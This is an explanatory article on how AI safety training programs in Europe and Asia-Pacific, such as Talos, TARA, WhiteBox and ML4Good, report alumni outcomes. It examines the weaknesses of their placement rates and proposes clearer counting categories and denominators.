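# Tracking where alumni of AI safety training programs in Europe and Asia end up, and what the counts show

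## What alumni tracking is and why regional programs rely on it

Alumni tracking means finding out what people do after a training program, usually through a survey or their public profiles, and counting the results. Organizers of AI safety training use these counts to show that their courses lead people into the field, and funders use them to decide which courses to pay for. The usual headline figure is a placement rate. A placement is an alumnus who holds, at a stated date, a role that the program counts as AI safety work. The placement rate is the number of placements divided by the size of a stated group, such as everyone admitted, everyone who finished or everyone who answered a survey. If a bootcamp admits 20 people, 18 finish, ten answer the survey and five of those ten have jobs in the field, its organizers can truthfully report 25%, 28% or 50%, depending on which group they divide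 by.

### The field, its hubs and the regional programs

AI safety work aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. It includes research, engineering, policy and supporting roles at AI companies, research nonprofits, universities, think tanks and public bodies such as the EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable AI models under the EU's AI Act.

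People in the field report that most AI safety jobs and funders are in two hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London with nearby Oxford and Cambridge, though there seems to be no published breakdown of jobs by city. The post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* adds Washington, DC, but US government jobs mostly require citizenship, so Washington matters less to Europeans and Asians looking for work. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* calls the London area the only significant hub in Europe, and notes that Britain has made it much harder for other Europeans to travel and work there. London's pull is probably growing. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) describes the United Kingdom as gaining influence through its AI safety institutions and community.

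A regional program is a training program run in or for continental Europe or Asia-Pacific, outside the hubs. The lightest kind is the reading group, in which a dozen or so people meet weekly to discuss set texts. The format hardly varies between countries. In the United States, for example, AISST, a student group at Harvard, runs the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which takes eight weeks and covers forecasts of AI progress, how developers train language models, how that training might go wrong, and current plans for making very capable systems safe.

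Bootcamps fit the teaching into about a week. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential camps for about 20 people, who pay only for travel. One track is for people going into technical work, and another is for those going into governance, strategy, operations and media. Three of the four European camps it announced for autumn 2026 were in France, and the other was in the UK.

Part-time courses suit people who cannot leave a job or a degree. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, meets in person every Saturday for 14 weeks in cities across Asia-Pacific. Participants program in pairs, work through parts of a curriculum from ARENA, a London technical bootcamp, and finish with a project of their own. In Manila, WhiteBox Research (2024) designed a similar five-month fellowship, with eight-hour Saturday sessions, to teach participants how to work out what goes on inside a neural network.

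Online project teams have no physical location. AI Safety Camp (2025) formed teams for January to April 2026 around projects it had already selected, which ranged from monitoring tools for AI models to a YouTube channel. The camp is connected to a region only through the people it reaches, and in its case for funding it emphasizes newcomers from places such as India.

The most expensive kind of program is a fellowship that ends with a paid post. According to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements*, about 50 people a year go through an eight-week reading group on AI policy and a one-week summit in Brussels, and Talos then matches the top fellows with six-month posts at think tanks, governments and international organizations. Talos pays for these posts, as the Centre for Future Generations, one of the hosts, confirms in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025).

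Comparing two alumni counts requires checking what each program means by "fellowship" and "placement". A fellowship can be eight weeks of reading or half a year of salaried work. Talos calls its six-month posts "placements", but a temporary post that the program itself funds is weaker evidence of where alumni end up than a job an employer pays for.

### From reading group to job

The usual path runs from a reading group or online course to a bootcamp, then to a research or policy fellowship, then to a job. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* divides this path by changes in the person, who hears about the risks, begins to think seriously about working on them, acquires the skills and finally picks a role. The programs' entry rules largely follow this order. ML4Good wants applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a course from BlueDot Impact, a London provider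 of online courses, and who are looking for a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project next. MATS, a selective research fellowship in Berkeley, comes later in the path. The *Overview* says that people who apply to MATS with no other experience have little chance, and recommends that they first try BlueDot, ARENA or the remote mentorship program SPAR.

Careers in AI safety don't always follow a single sequence of programs. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that people in the field speak of a ladder of fellowships, but it favors a grid, with readiness on one axis and track (technical, policy and so on) on the other, because a person can be advanced in one track and a beginner in another. Experienced people may find no obvious place on the ladder. In *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience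 described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

Still, the rough order explains a basic difficulty for regional programs. Many of them work with people at the early stages, but funders judge them by what happens at the late stages. The early stages also take in far more people. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, reports that ML4Good reaches 250 students a year and that AI Safety Collab, an introductory course, reached more than 300 in one quarter of 2025. Talos takes about 50 people a year. Most people who start will therefore not reach a fellowship like Talos, even if their reading group was good.

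The path into AI safety work can also take years. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the London research organization Apollo Research, received a book on superintelligence in his first week of university in 2015. He then studied cognitive science and computer science, began a doctorate in machine learning, took up safety research on a grant in 2022 and went through MATS in early 2023 before starting Apollo. His story comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Hobbhahn is hardly typical, but even if only two years pass between a bootcamp and a job, many other things could have led to the job.

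Fellowships don't always lead straight to work either. Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine "late-stage" fellowships, meaning those that could plausibly lead directly to a job, and found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. If that happens even after late-stage fellowships, organizers of an eight-day camp should expect many of their alumni to be in another program when they send the follow-up survey. Some organizers therefore count the next step itself as a success. WhiteBox aimed to get at least one fellow "counterfactually accepted" by the end of 2024 into a research fellowship, role or grant of at least half-time, and estimated a 75% chance of success. That is a sensible target for a young program, but meeting it doesn't show how valuable the program is, because the next fellowship's value depends in turn on where its own alumni go.

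### Why programs count people

Funders of AI safety training want to lower the risk from AI, but nobody can observe whether the risk has fallen. When a disaster doesn't happen, there is no record of who prevented it. Research is visible, but experts disagree about which research helps. Careers are easier to track because an outsider can usually check whether someone works at, for example, the EU AI Office.

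Holton and Yagudin set out this reasoning in an assessment of AI Safety Camp that the camp's organizers commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research. They broke a research field's output down into the number of researchers, how hard they work, how productive they are and how well the field matches them to projects. They counted new researchers because a short camp, though it might affect all four factors, probably could not change the other three for long, and those three are very hard to measure. They acknowledged assuming that more safety research is good and that the field lacks people. If it lacks money instead, they wrote, producing more researchers will not advance it.

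Funders reason in much the same way. Coefficient Giving's team for "capacity-building", which mostly means getting more capable people into the field, gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2020 and 2023 it surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, about what had shaped their careers, partly to evaluate its own grants. In the 2023 round, 60% of 329 respondents put a program or organization that the team was funding among their four most important influences. This is decent evidence that such programs play a part in the careers of people who enter the field. The survey can't show how many people attended the same programs and went elsewhere, because it went only to people who were already in the field or seemed likely to enter it. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025), a grantmaker at the same funder, describes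 being surprised by how high the return on these programs looked. The first evidence in the piece is a steep rise in applications, which measures demand for the programs rather than their results.

Regional programs have particular reasons to rely on alumni counts. An eight-day bootcamp mostly produces trained people, whereas a long research fellowship also produces papers and sometimes new organizations. Their funders also tend to be far away. Talos says that most of its budget has historically come from Coefficient Giving, and a grantmaker in another country who has never met a cohort can still compare percentages. So Talos puts its alumni count near the top of its appeal for donations, followed by the cost of one six-month post, €20,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) announces a $129,000 grant for launching careers and strengthening Europe's pool of AI policy talent.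 Programs also show alumni outcomes to applicants. ML4Good names its alumni's employers in its call for applications, and TARA includes the results of a six-month follow-up in its own.

### What a count leaves open

Dorota, an invented alumna, is a software engineer in Kraków. She joins a local reading group in autumn 2023 and attends a bootcamp in France the following spring. In the summer of 2025 she does a research fellowship in London, and in January 2026 a London nonprofit hires her to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The bootcamp's organizers are right to record a placement, but the placement alone doesn't show how much the bootcamp helped her get the job.

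**Would Dorota have entered the field anyway?** The counterfactual is what would have happened to her without the bootcamp, which can be estimated but not observed. Dorota had given up her evenings to a reading group for months before she applied, so she might well have found another way in. The selection effect is the part of alumni success that comes from whom a program admitted rather than what it did for them. It could be large, because programs deliberately choose motivated and able people. In its appeal for 2025, Talos Network (2024) reported nearly 1,000 applications for its spring cohort and planned to take 35 to 40 fellows over two cohorts, or roughly one applicant in fifty. People selected that strictly would do well in many settings. Holton and Yagudin raise the same worry about AI Safety Camp, which draws on people already interested in the subject.

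In a middle case, Dorota might have reached the same job without the bootcamp, but not until 2027. Entering the field sooner than one otherwise would have is called acceleration, and it has value, though less than a whole career. A contributor to the Coefficient Giving essay describes a similar case, saying they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship made them useful much faster.

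Displacement happens when an alumnus takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Even if the bootcamp did change Dorota's mind, the London nonprofit had other candidates, and if the runner-up was as good, the nonprofit gained nothing by hiring her. A commenter under the Talos appeal for donations said their biggest question was whether Talos fellows reduce the risk from AI more than "the counterfactual hire" would. The answer surely depends on the role. The *Overview* describes plenty of people eager to do technical research and too few with skills in communications, information security or running a growing organization, so a program that trains a security specialist probably displaces less than one that trains another junior researcher.

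**Which program gets the credit?** The reading group, the bootcamp and the London fellowship can each list Dorota among their successes. Each list is accurate, but a funder who adds them up will count three placements for one person in one job. Attribution means dividing the credit for one career among the programs the person attended, though some of it may belong to no program. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 11% of respondents put the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, among their top four influences. A mid-career grantmaker who commented on the *Overview* traced their start to a job advertisement on LinkedIn, followed by encouragement from a college classmate who worked at the hiring organization, and took a BlueDot course only later.

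Programs in London seldom have to consider whether it matters where their alumni work. For a regional program, the answer depends on its goals, and some programs have two at once. ML4Good tells applicants in its *Autumn '26 Re-application* (2026) that each camp should serve its own part of the world, partly to build regional connections and communities. By that standard, Dorota's move to London is a loss to Poland, at least for now. It may still be a gain for AI safety work overall, if she does more good among colleagues in London than she could have done in Kraków. WhiteBox wants a thriving AI safety community in Southeast Asia, but it also wants its fellows to get into programs such as MATS, which would take the best of them out of Manila for a while and perhaps permanently.

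Policy work often depends on location. Somebody has to advise on and enforce European AI law from inside Europe, and a Talos alumnus who leaves Brussels for California no longer does that. Technical work is easier to do from elsewhere. *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* acknowledges that contributing from outside the main centers is harder, but argues that people can research the technical side of AI governance almost anywhere. Some people defend concentration because people in a hub learn from one another and meet employers. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* accepts this as a real argument against its own proposal, but responds that a field packed into a few cities risks groupthink and that local centers can produce founders who create jobs where they live.

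Some alumni cannot move. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* explains that TARA's founders started it because full-time fellowships overseas shut out many skilled engineers and researchers. Counting only jobs in the hubs would miss much of what such a program is for. A count of only those who stayed in Australia would also leave out Ryan Kidd, whom TARA lists among its advisors. Kidd helped run a student group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate, went through the MATS pilot and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

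## What regional programs publish about their alumni

Talos, TARA, WhiteBox and ML4Good have all published figures on what their alumni went on to do, but they don't count the same things. Talos counts people who moved into a relevant role. TARA also counts people who got into another fellowship, and the figures WhiteBox gave in 2024 are mostly about invitations and interest. Most of these numbers come from appeals to donors or calls for applications, which rarely have room to explain methods, so readers often have to work out which group a percentage refers to.

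### Job counts from Talos and TARA

Talos Network has the largest count. In its November 2025 appeal for donations, it reported that 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) had moved since 2022 into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". The employers it named include the EU AI Office, Britain's AI safety institute, the OECD, national parliaments and two think tanks, RAND Europe and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS).

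Talos gives both numbers, 58 of 83 alumni, so readers can check the percentage, which would shift by about a point with one person more or less. Readers can't tell how Talos found out what the 83 were doing, what makes a contribution "direct", or when an alumnus had to hold the role. The wording covers anyone who has made the move since 2022, so the 58 might include someone who took a policy job in 2023 and left for a bank a year later. The figure therefore may not be a placement rate at any particular date.

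The size of the group is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the appeal, Talos describes an alumni network of over 100 professionals. The gap may be harmless, since the newest fellows may not have had time to look for work, or the network may include people who never did the fellowship. But 83 could also be the number of alumni whose outcomes Talos knows. If there were exactly 100 alumni and Talos didn't know the outcomes of 17, the true share would be between 58%, if none of the 17 has a relevant role, and 75%, if all of them do.

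It matters more whether the 58 include people in the six-month posts that Talos pays for. Some of the organizations that host these posts are also among the employers Talos names, including CEPS and the OECD, which hosts fellows at OECD.AI, its AI policy observatory. The overlap might mean that hosts hire fellows they have tried out. According to Talos Network, many partner organizations have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022 and see Talos as their best channel for recruiting full-time staff. Talos also writes that the posts significantly improve a fellow's chances of getting a "high impact role", which suggests that it sees the role as coming after the post, but it doesn't state a rule for whether people in the posts are counted.

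If ten of the 58 were in posts funded by Talos, for example, the share with jobs funded by someone else would fall from 70% to 58%. This matters particularly to donors because Talos is asking them to fund more of these posts. If the posts count as outcomes, each donation raises the number that Talos can show to the next donor.

Talos describes its success as "independently validated" by a 2025 survey of hiring needs conducted by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. AI safety organizations in that survey ranked Talos second in the world as a source of AI policy talent. The ranking is useful evidence of a good reputation, because employers see the candidates and have little reason to flatter a training program. It can't confirm the 70% figure, because employers could think highly of the fellows they meet without knowing what happened to the rest.

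TARA's numbers are much smaller, but its report on the first cohort accounts for everyone from application to final survey. The program ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. It admitted 21 of 46 applicants, 19 finished, and all 19 answered the survey. A deposit probably helped keep participants until the end, when the organizers ran the survey. Each participant paid 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they attended at least ten of the 14 sessions and completed a project.

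Of the 19 who finished, 15 (79%) were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before the program, six of them much more. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was hard. The share falls to 71% of those admitted if neither of the two who dropped out was more motivated. These are intentions, which participants reported to the organizers at the end of the course. TARA also reports some early outcomes. One participant had accepted an offer from a research program, and three others had part-time AI safety roles that they got through their projects. These four are far fewer than the 15 who were more motivated, which is unsurprising so soon after the course but shows how much the two measures can differ.

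The survey also asked participants how likely they would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 answered 30% or lower. Few programs ask such a specific question about what participants would have done without them, and participants can probably answer it better than a question about which job they would have had. But the question only covers coursework, and someone who would never have finished the curriculum alone might still have found a way into the field.

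A year later, a call for applications reported job outcomes. TARA (2026) said that 60% of the 2025 graduates it surveyed (nine of 15 "tracked") had secured a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. This is unusually complete for a recruitment post, because it gives a numerator, a denominator and a time limit, but it leaves out anyone TARA didn't track. If the 2025 graduates are the 19 people who finished the first cohort, the figure leaves out four of them, and the share for the whole group lies between 47%, if none of the four secured a position, and 68%, if all of them did.

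Even with perfect tracking, 15 people are too few to support a prediction about the next cohort. One person's outcome changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. The standard 95% confidence interval, the range of long-run rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 36% to 80%. The nine successes also mix fellowships and jobs in unknown proportions. If six of the nine were fellowships, TARA would be mainly a feeder program, whose alumni typically go on to another program before they get a job, but if six were jobs, it would be closer to what Talos reports. So TARA's 60% and Talos's 70% aren't enough to rank the two programs.

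The same post has a second figure, "91% more likely to pursue a career in AI safety", without the number of respondents. It presumably means that 91% of those who answered felt more likely to pursue such a career, not that their chances rose by 91%. The figure is higher than the first cohort's 79% and probably includes later participants, since the post's satisfaction score also differs from the first cohort's. The nine of 15 is less flattering, but it is the better figure to quote for TARA's results because it can be checked.

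### WhiteBox's targets in Manila

WhiteBox Research published its main figures in mid-2024, in a funding appeal for a second cohort. The first cohort was still in its research phase, so it had no long-term outcomes yet. WhiteBox had received 53 applications and admitted 13 people aged 18 to 26, with an average age of 21. Ten of the 13 continued from training to the research phase. During training, the average participant's interest in becoming a safety researcher rose from "neutral" to one of their top three career plans. Ten of the 13 answered a question about whether they would recommend the training, giving an average score of 9.5 out of 10.

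The closest thing to a career outcome was an invitation to join Apart Lab, a research program run by Apart Research. Five of the fellows, 38% of those admitted, were invited after winning prizes in two of Apart Research's shorter weekend research competitions. A WhiteBox staff member deserves some of the credit for the prizes, having been on one winning team and advised the other. A less careful program might have reported all five invitations as research fellowships, but WhiteBox didn't count them as placements. It expected at least one of the five to end up working at Apart Lab half-time or more.

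WhiteBox also set numerical targets and gave a probability for each, which is much rarer. By the end of 2024, it wanted to get one fellow into a research fellowship, role or grant and have at least four fellows spending ten hours a week on research or further study, which it gave a 79% chance. It gave a 54% chance that its fellows would solve or make substantial progress on four open problems in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, by the end of September. It defined "substantial progress" by comparison with a particular piece of published research, so that an outsider could judge whether a fellow's work was rigorous enough. It aimed to get two more fellows into fellowships, roles or grants in the first five months of 2025, and gave this a 65% chance if it met the 2024 target.

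Probabilities make results easier to interpret. If a program reports only that one fellow got into a research fellowship, readers can't tell whether its organizers are pleased or disappointed. WhiteBox's readers know in advance that it expected roughly one and that none would be a bad sign. The forecasts may be generous or cautious because the program's own three-person team made them, but anyone can check them later. WhiteBox also opened questions about several of the targets on Manifold, a public prediction market.

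The fellowship target also changed. In a spring 2024 progress update, WhiteBox's co-founder Brian Tan described the goal as getting one fellow into a full-time research fellowship such as MATS. By the summer, a half-time position was enough, a role or grant also counted, and the examples included Apart Lab and SPAR. WhiteBox acknowledged that some fellowships are harder to get into than others and explained why it set the bar at half-time. It first put the chance of success at 52%, then raised it to 75% because of invitations from Apart Lab, which would have improved the odds of meeting the original target much less. WhiteBox was right to make the change publicly and before the deadline, but a later report that the program met its target would need to specify which version it met.

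Tan later closed two of WhiteBox's grants with final reports that link to a retrospective on the first cohort. The appeal's account ends before most of the outcomes could have happened, so a funder who wants to know how the fellows did should start with the retrospective and compare its results with the targets.

### Employers, students and costs

ML4Good's calls for applications don't include a placement rate. In its call for the summer 2026 camps, ML4Good (2026) writes that alumni have gone on to roles at organizations including the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute. This helps applicants see that alumni do get such jobs, but not how often. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked at ML4Good, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that it was running 12 bootcamps that year, with about 20 participants each. The six organizations could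 represent six alumni out of several hundred, or many more. The list also mixes kinds of destination, since MATS is itself a training program.

ML4Good's alumni outcomes in Asia and Europe are hard to separate. It has run most of its camps in Europe and Latin America, held one in Singapore in September 2025 and expected to add one in East Asia in 2026. A single alumni figure for the whole organization would mostly reflect Europe and Latin America. A funder in Singapore would need the figure for the Singapore camp, which will be as uncertain as TARA's because a cohort has 20 people.

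ML4Good collects data on its participants. When they apply, they agree to complete surveys after the bootcamp, which Oliveira told Gaspar are important for measuring impact. They don't sign anything, and there is little other contact afterwards apart from occasional meetups and updates. Oliveira also said that ML4Good's founder had tried several formats, including hackathons and online courses, and had concluded that a bootcamp brought people into full-time AI safety work at the lowest cost. This claim about outcomes is why ML4Good runs bootcamps, but the interview includes no numbers to support it.

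CeSIA reports that specialized AI safety programs use its course materials to teach more than 550 students a year. The total includes students from ML4Good and from AI Safety Collab, which CeSIA expected to grow to more than 1,000 students. A new course from AI Safety India was due to start in mid-2025. CeSIA presents the figures as evidence that organizers choose its materials on merit, which is reasonable, but they don't cover jobs. They also overlap with other programs' figures, because both CeSIA and ML4Good count the students at ML4Good camps.

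A cost per outcome, like a list of employers, depends on what counts as an outcome. Future Academy, a career fellowship, cost $229,726 including staff salaries, which its organizers put at $11,000 per fellow and about $10,000 per "counterfactual expected career contribution". These figures imply slightly more than one contribution per fellow, so a contribution can't mean a person who got a job because of the program. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* put the cost of each new researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field at $12,000 to $30,000. Future Academy looks cheaper only if a career contribution is worth as much as a new researcher, and the names alone give no reason to think so. Future Academy's organizers warned that their conclusions could easily change within six months.

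### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 training programs had published about their results. She had no stake in any of them and had attended none. An AI system searched for reports and extracted the findings, and she then checked every figure against the live page. This check wouldn't catch a report that the search had missed, so the counts of what programs haven't published are a little less certain than the counts of what they have.

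The 17 programs were MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, SPAR, Pathfinder, the Global Challenges Project, Kairos, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research, Talos, Astra, Anthropic Fellows, MARS, ERA Cambridge and the Horizon Fellowship. Only Talos is clearly regional. AI Safety Camp and Apart Research work largely online and reach people in Europe and Asia, as the WhiteBox fellows' prizes show, but they don't serve one region. The audit did not include TARA, WhiteBox or ML4Good. It therefore mainly covers the larger programs that regional programs send alumni to and compare themselves with.

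Thomas-Walters audited programs for five things, and most had none of them. ML4Good's program director, who posts online as jack s, replied that the audit had prompted ML4Good to publish its impact assessment the day before. ML4Good had previously used the assessment in a funding application but had not released it. The right-hand column gives the director's account of how ML4Good does on the same five points.

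| What the audit looked for | Programs that published it, out of 17 | ML4Good's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group, control or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 | No, but ML4Good aims to do this for its next cohort |
| A response rate for the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 | Yes |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 | Yes |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 | No, but fixed before the alumni survey |
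| Caveats alongside the headline figure | 2 | Yes |

The zero in the first row is the most serious result, because it means that any program that mentions the counterfactual relies on what participants say about it. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the programs score applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have what they need to follow up with people who scored just below the admission cutoff.

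According to the director, ML4Good now meets three of the five criteria and has also tried to extrapolate its results to alumni who didn't answer. That extrapolation needs scrutiny, because if alumni with good news are more likely to reply, assuming that the others did equally well will make the figure too high. Fixing the outcome measures before the survey stops organizers from choosing whichever definition gives the best result. It would be safer to fix them before the cohort starts, because by the time of a survey organizers have usually heard informally how some of their alumni are doing.

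Two regional programs outside the audit already did some of what it found missing. WhiteBox set targets for its second cohort before that cohort began, which none of the 17 audited programs had done. TARA stated how many of its first graduates answered its final survey and how many it had tracked a year later. Neither step took much money or any special expertise. Small programs could also make more use of their size, since it is easier to reach everyone in a cohort of 19 than in one of several hundred.

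Thomas-Walters found that the highest figures tended to appear in the least rigorous documents. LASR Labs, a London research program, put the share of its alumni who had gone on to work in AI safety or security at 90%, but only in recruitment posts. Talos's 70% appeared only in its donation appeal. Neither had published a full report on its results. MATS and ARENA had, and their figures were lower and came with limitations. One likely reason is that a program writing a longer report has to decide how to count people who didn't reply or whose jobs are borderline cases, while a program choosing a single number for an advertisement will naturally pick a favorable one.

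The audit also suggested, from a few examples, that rigor falls as funding rises. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only program to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million and stated that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates. Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that MATS has the most money of these programs and tries to share a lot of data, including a 46% response rate for its alumni survey. He also thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money. If so, the camp's need for money may explain its openness better than a general link between small budgets and rigor does.

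Kidd also replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but never released the investigations. ML4Good's assessment is unpublished too, so a program with no published evaluation may still have been evaluated. But applicants can't use a private evaluation to choose a program, other donors can't check it, and a new organizer in Warsaw or Seoul can't learn from its methods. Another commenter added that a grantmaker picks the best of the grants on offer, which is different from measuring what a program changed. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but doubted that anyone could easily hire one with enough knowledge of AI safety.

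Several programs gave different figures in different places, such as one placement rate on a recruitment page and another on a page of accomplishments. Thomas-Walters didn't name the programs and attributed the differences to ordinary updating. Recording the date and source document for each figure would help anyone who collects them, but common standards would help more. Coefficient Giving has noticed that career programs vary widely in how they monitor outcomes, and has said it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Many regional programs would probably adopt whatever standards their main funder asked for.

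### The regional figures side by side

The table leaves out Future Academy, AI Safety Camp and the hub programs. Percentages in brackets are shares of the group in the third column. For ML4Good, the table covers only the call for applications, so readers can look for a placement figure in the assessment ML4Good published in 2026.

| Program | Published figure | Group | Date | Source of the data | Document |
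|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | 58 moved into AI policy or safety roles (70%) | 83 alumni | 2022 to 2025 | Not stated | Donation appeal |
| TARA | 15 more motivated to pursue a safety career (79%) | 19 who finished the first cohort | 2025, end of program | Survey, all 19 answered | Program report |
| TARA | 4 with a research program offer or part-time safety role (21%) | 19 who finished the first cohort | 2025, soon after the program | Not stated | Program report |
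| TARA | 9 with a fellowship or safety role within a year (60%) | 15 tracked 2025 graduates | Summer 2026 | Survey | Recruitment post |
| TARA | 91% more likely to pursue a safety career | Not stated | Summer 2026 | Not stated | Recruitment post |
| WhiteBox | 5 invited to Apart Lab (38%) | 13 admitted to the first cohort | Mid-2024 | Organizers' account | Funding appeal |
| WhiteBox | Average interest rose from neutral to a top-three career plan | First cohort, number of answers not stated | Mid-2024 | Participants' own ratings | Funding appeal |
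| ML4Good | Six employers or programs named, no count | Not stated | Summer 2026 | Not stated | Recruitment post |
| CeSIA | More than 550 students a year, no job outcomes | Students in programs that use its materials | 2025 | Not stated | Website |

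## Defining a placement, finding the alumni and handling those who do not reply

To calculate a placement rate, organizers have to decide which roles count, whom to include in the denominator, when to check, where to look and what to assume about alumni they can't reach.

### What counts as AI safety work

A survey that MATS ran in early to mid-2024 shows how much the placement rate depends on whether independent researchers count. Of the 72 alumni who responded, all from the first four MATS programs (the last in summer 2023), 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, or limiting the damage if they don't. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reported both percentages and their total, 78%, so readers can choose which definition to use. The survey is now mainly of historical interest.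 In a 2026 call for applications, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. This figure is comparable to the 78% only if both treat independent researchers in the same way.

The best reason to count independent researchers as placed is that some do good work on grants. But they don't need an employer, so anyone who has left a job and is reading papers at home can use the label. Independent research can also be a step toward leaving the field. One MATS respondent called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another had found short-term grants too stressful.

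A simple test for a placement is whether somebody pays for the work. The American Bar Association, which accredits US law schools, uses this test for graduates' jobs. Under its *Employment Protocols for the Class of 2023* (2022), a volunteer is not employed, even if the volunteering might lead to a paid job. A researcher with a grant would probably pass a test like this, and one living on savings would not.

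The placement rate also depends on how many hours of safety work count as a placement. About five months after a 2024 extension program, MATS found that 61% of participants were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. If the two groups don't overlap, the placement rate is 61% when only full-time work counts and 83% when any safety-related work does.

Degrees are harder to classify because their titles give little information about the research. In the 2024 survey, one MATS alumnus was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and continuing research begun at MATS. Another had a postdoctoral position on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Public profiles might list both simply as university researchers. Only the first has a reasonable claim to be in the field, but organizers would have to ask about the research topic to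 know that.

Organizers should also ask when each alumnus got the offer. At the end of ARENA's fifth program, eight participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time work in technical AI safety within four months, mostly as research scientists or doctoral students. Most of them already had these offers when the program began. ARENA disclosed this, but a count of eight placements alone would have credited the program with offers that participants had secured earlier.

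TARA counts a further fellowship as a success, alongside a job. That's fair for a part-time course that prepares people for more advanced programs. NACE, the National Association of Colleges and Employers, also counts fellowships, part-time work and further study as positive career outcomes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on how American colleges should report what their graduates do. It avoids the term "placement rate" because colleges don't place anyone, and it declines to judge whether a job relates to the graduate's degree. Colleges don't need to judge this because any good next step will do, but AI safety funders are paying for people in one field, so their grantees have to decide which jobs belong to it.

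The most disputed cases are at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Three alumni in the 2024 survey said they worked on AI capabilities, or making AI more powerful. According to the job descriptions MATS published, one was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, where developers first train a model on large amounts of data. Another worked on both alignment and pretraining there, and the third was at an incubator, working on startups meant to improve AI safety. Many people would count the third as safety work. Some would count all three because they think a safety-minded person does good anywhere inside such a company, while others think building stronger models makes the problem worse. Counting everyone at Anthropic as a placement hides this disagreement.

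Organizers can avoid most of these arguments by publishing a count for each kind of outcome, so readers can add up the ones they accept. The ABA does this for law schools, with separate categories for jobs that the school itself funds, graduate study, jobs that haven't started and unknown outcomes. The Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR) does something similar for coding bootcamps. Its *Standards and Implementation Governing Outcomes Reports for 2022 Graduates* (2024) separates full-time jobs of more than six months from full-time contracts of three to six months, and a Talos post would count as the latter. An AI safety program could adapt these systems as follows.

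| What the alumnus is doing | Category |
|---|---|
| Working for an AI safety nonprofit, or on an AI company's safety team | AI safety job |
| Working in a temporary post that the training program pays for | Program-funded post |
| Doing safety research on a grant, with no employer | Independent research, funded |
| Doing safety research on savings | Independent research, unfunded |
| Studying for a doctorate on a safety topic | Safety-related study |
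| Attending another bootcamp or fellowship | Further training |
| Training new models at a frontier AI company | AI work outside safety |
| Waiting to start a job | Accepted offer |
| Working or studying in another field, or looking for work | Outside the field |
| Not replying, with no reliable public information | Unknown |

Each person should go in only one row, according to their main activity. Otherwise the shares can add up to more than 100%, as they do in the University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026), where 62% of data science graduates had a first job in the field, 34% were still looking for one and 28% had kept the job they held while studying.

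### Whom to divide by

The safest denominator for a placement rate is everyone the program admitted, because organizers can't change that group after seeing the results. A rate based only on finishers can hide bad teaching that made people drop out, or successes among people who left because they had found a job. For TARA's 2025 course, the nine known successes are 43% of the 21 people admitted, 47% of the 19 who finished and 60% of the 15 whom TARA tracked.

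CIRR requires bootcamps to fix the group early. By the third day of class, a school sends an independent auditor a list of everyone enrolled. Students who leave while they can still get a full refund don't count as enrolled, but students who leave later do. This is a sensible compromise, since readers learn little about a course from someone who tried it for a day.

CIRR schools also ask students at the start why they enrolled. A student may want a new job in the field, plan to stay with a current employer, intend to go on to a degree or just want to learn. Schools leave students who weren't looking for a new job out of their employment results. Students can correct a mistake on the form, but they can't change their answer later, so a school can't persuade unemployed graduates to say that they never wanted a job. AI safety programs could ask the same question, so that a civil servant who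 attends a bootcamp to understand AI better and then returns to the same ministry isn't counted as a failed placement. But programs should also publish the placement rate for all participants, because otherwise they could raise the rate for job seekers by encouraging uncertain applicants to tick "just want to learn".

Small mistakes about who belongs in the group can change the results a lot. MATS first reported that 7% of its respondents worked on AI capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person out of 72. Of the five people first counted, two hadn't finished the program before winter 2023–24, so they fell outside the group the report covered, and two had answered too late for the rest of the analysis.

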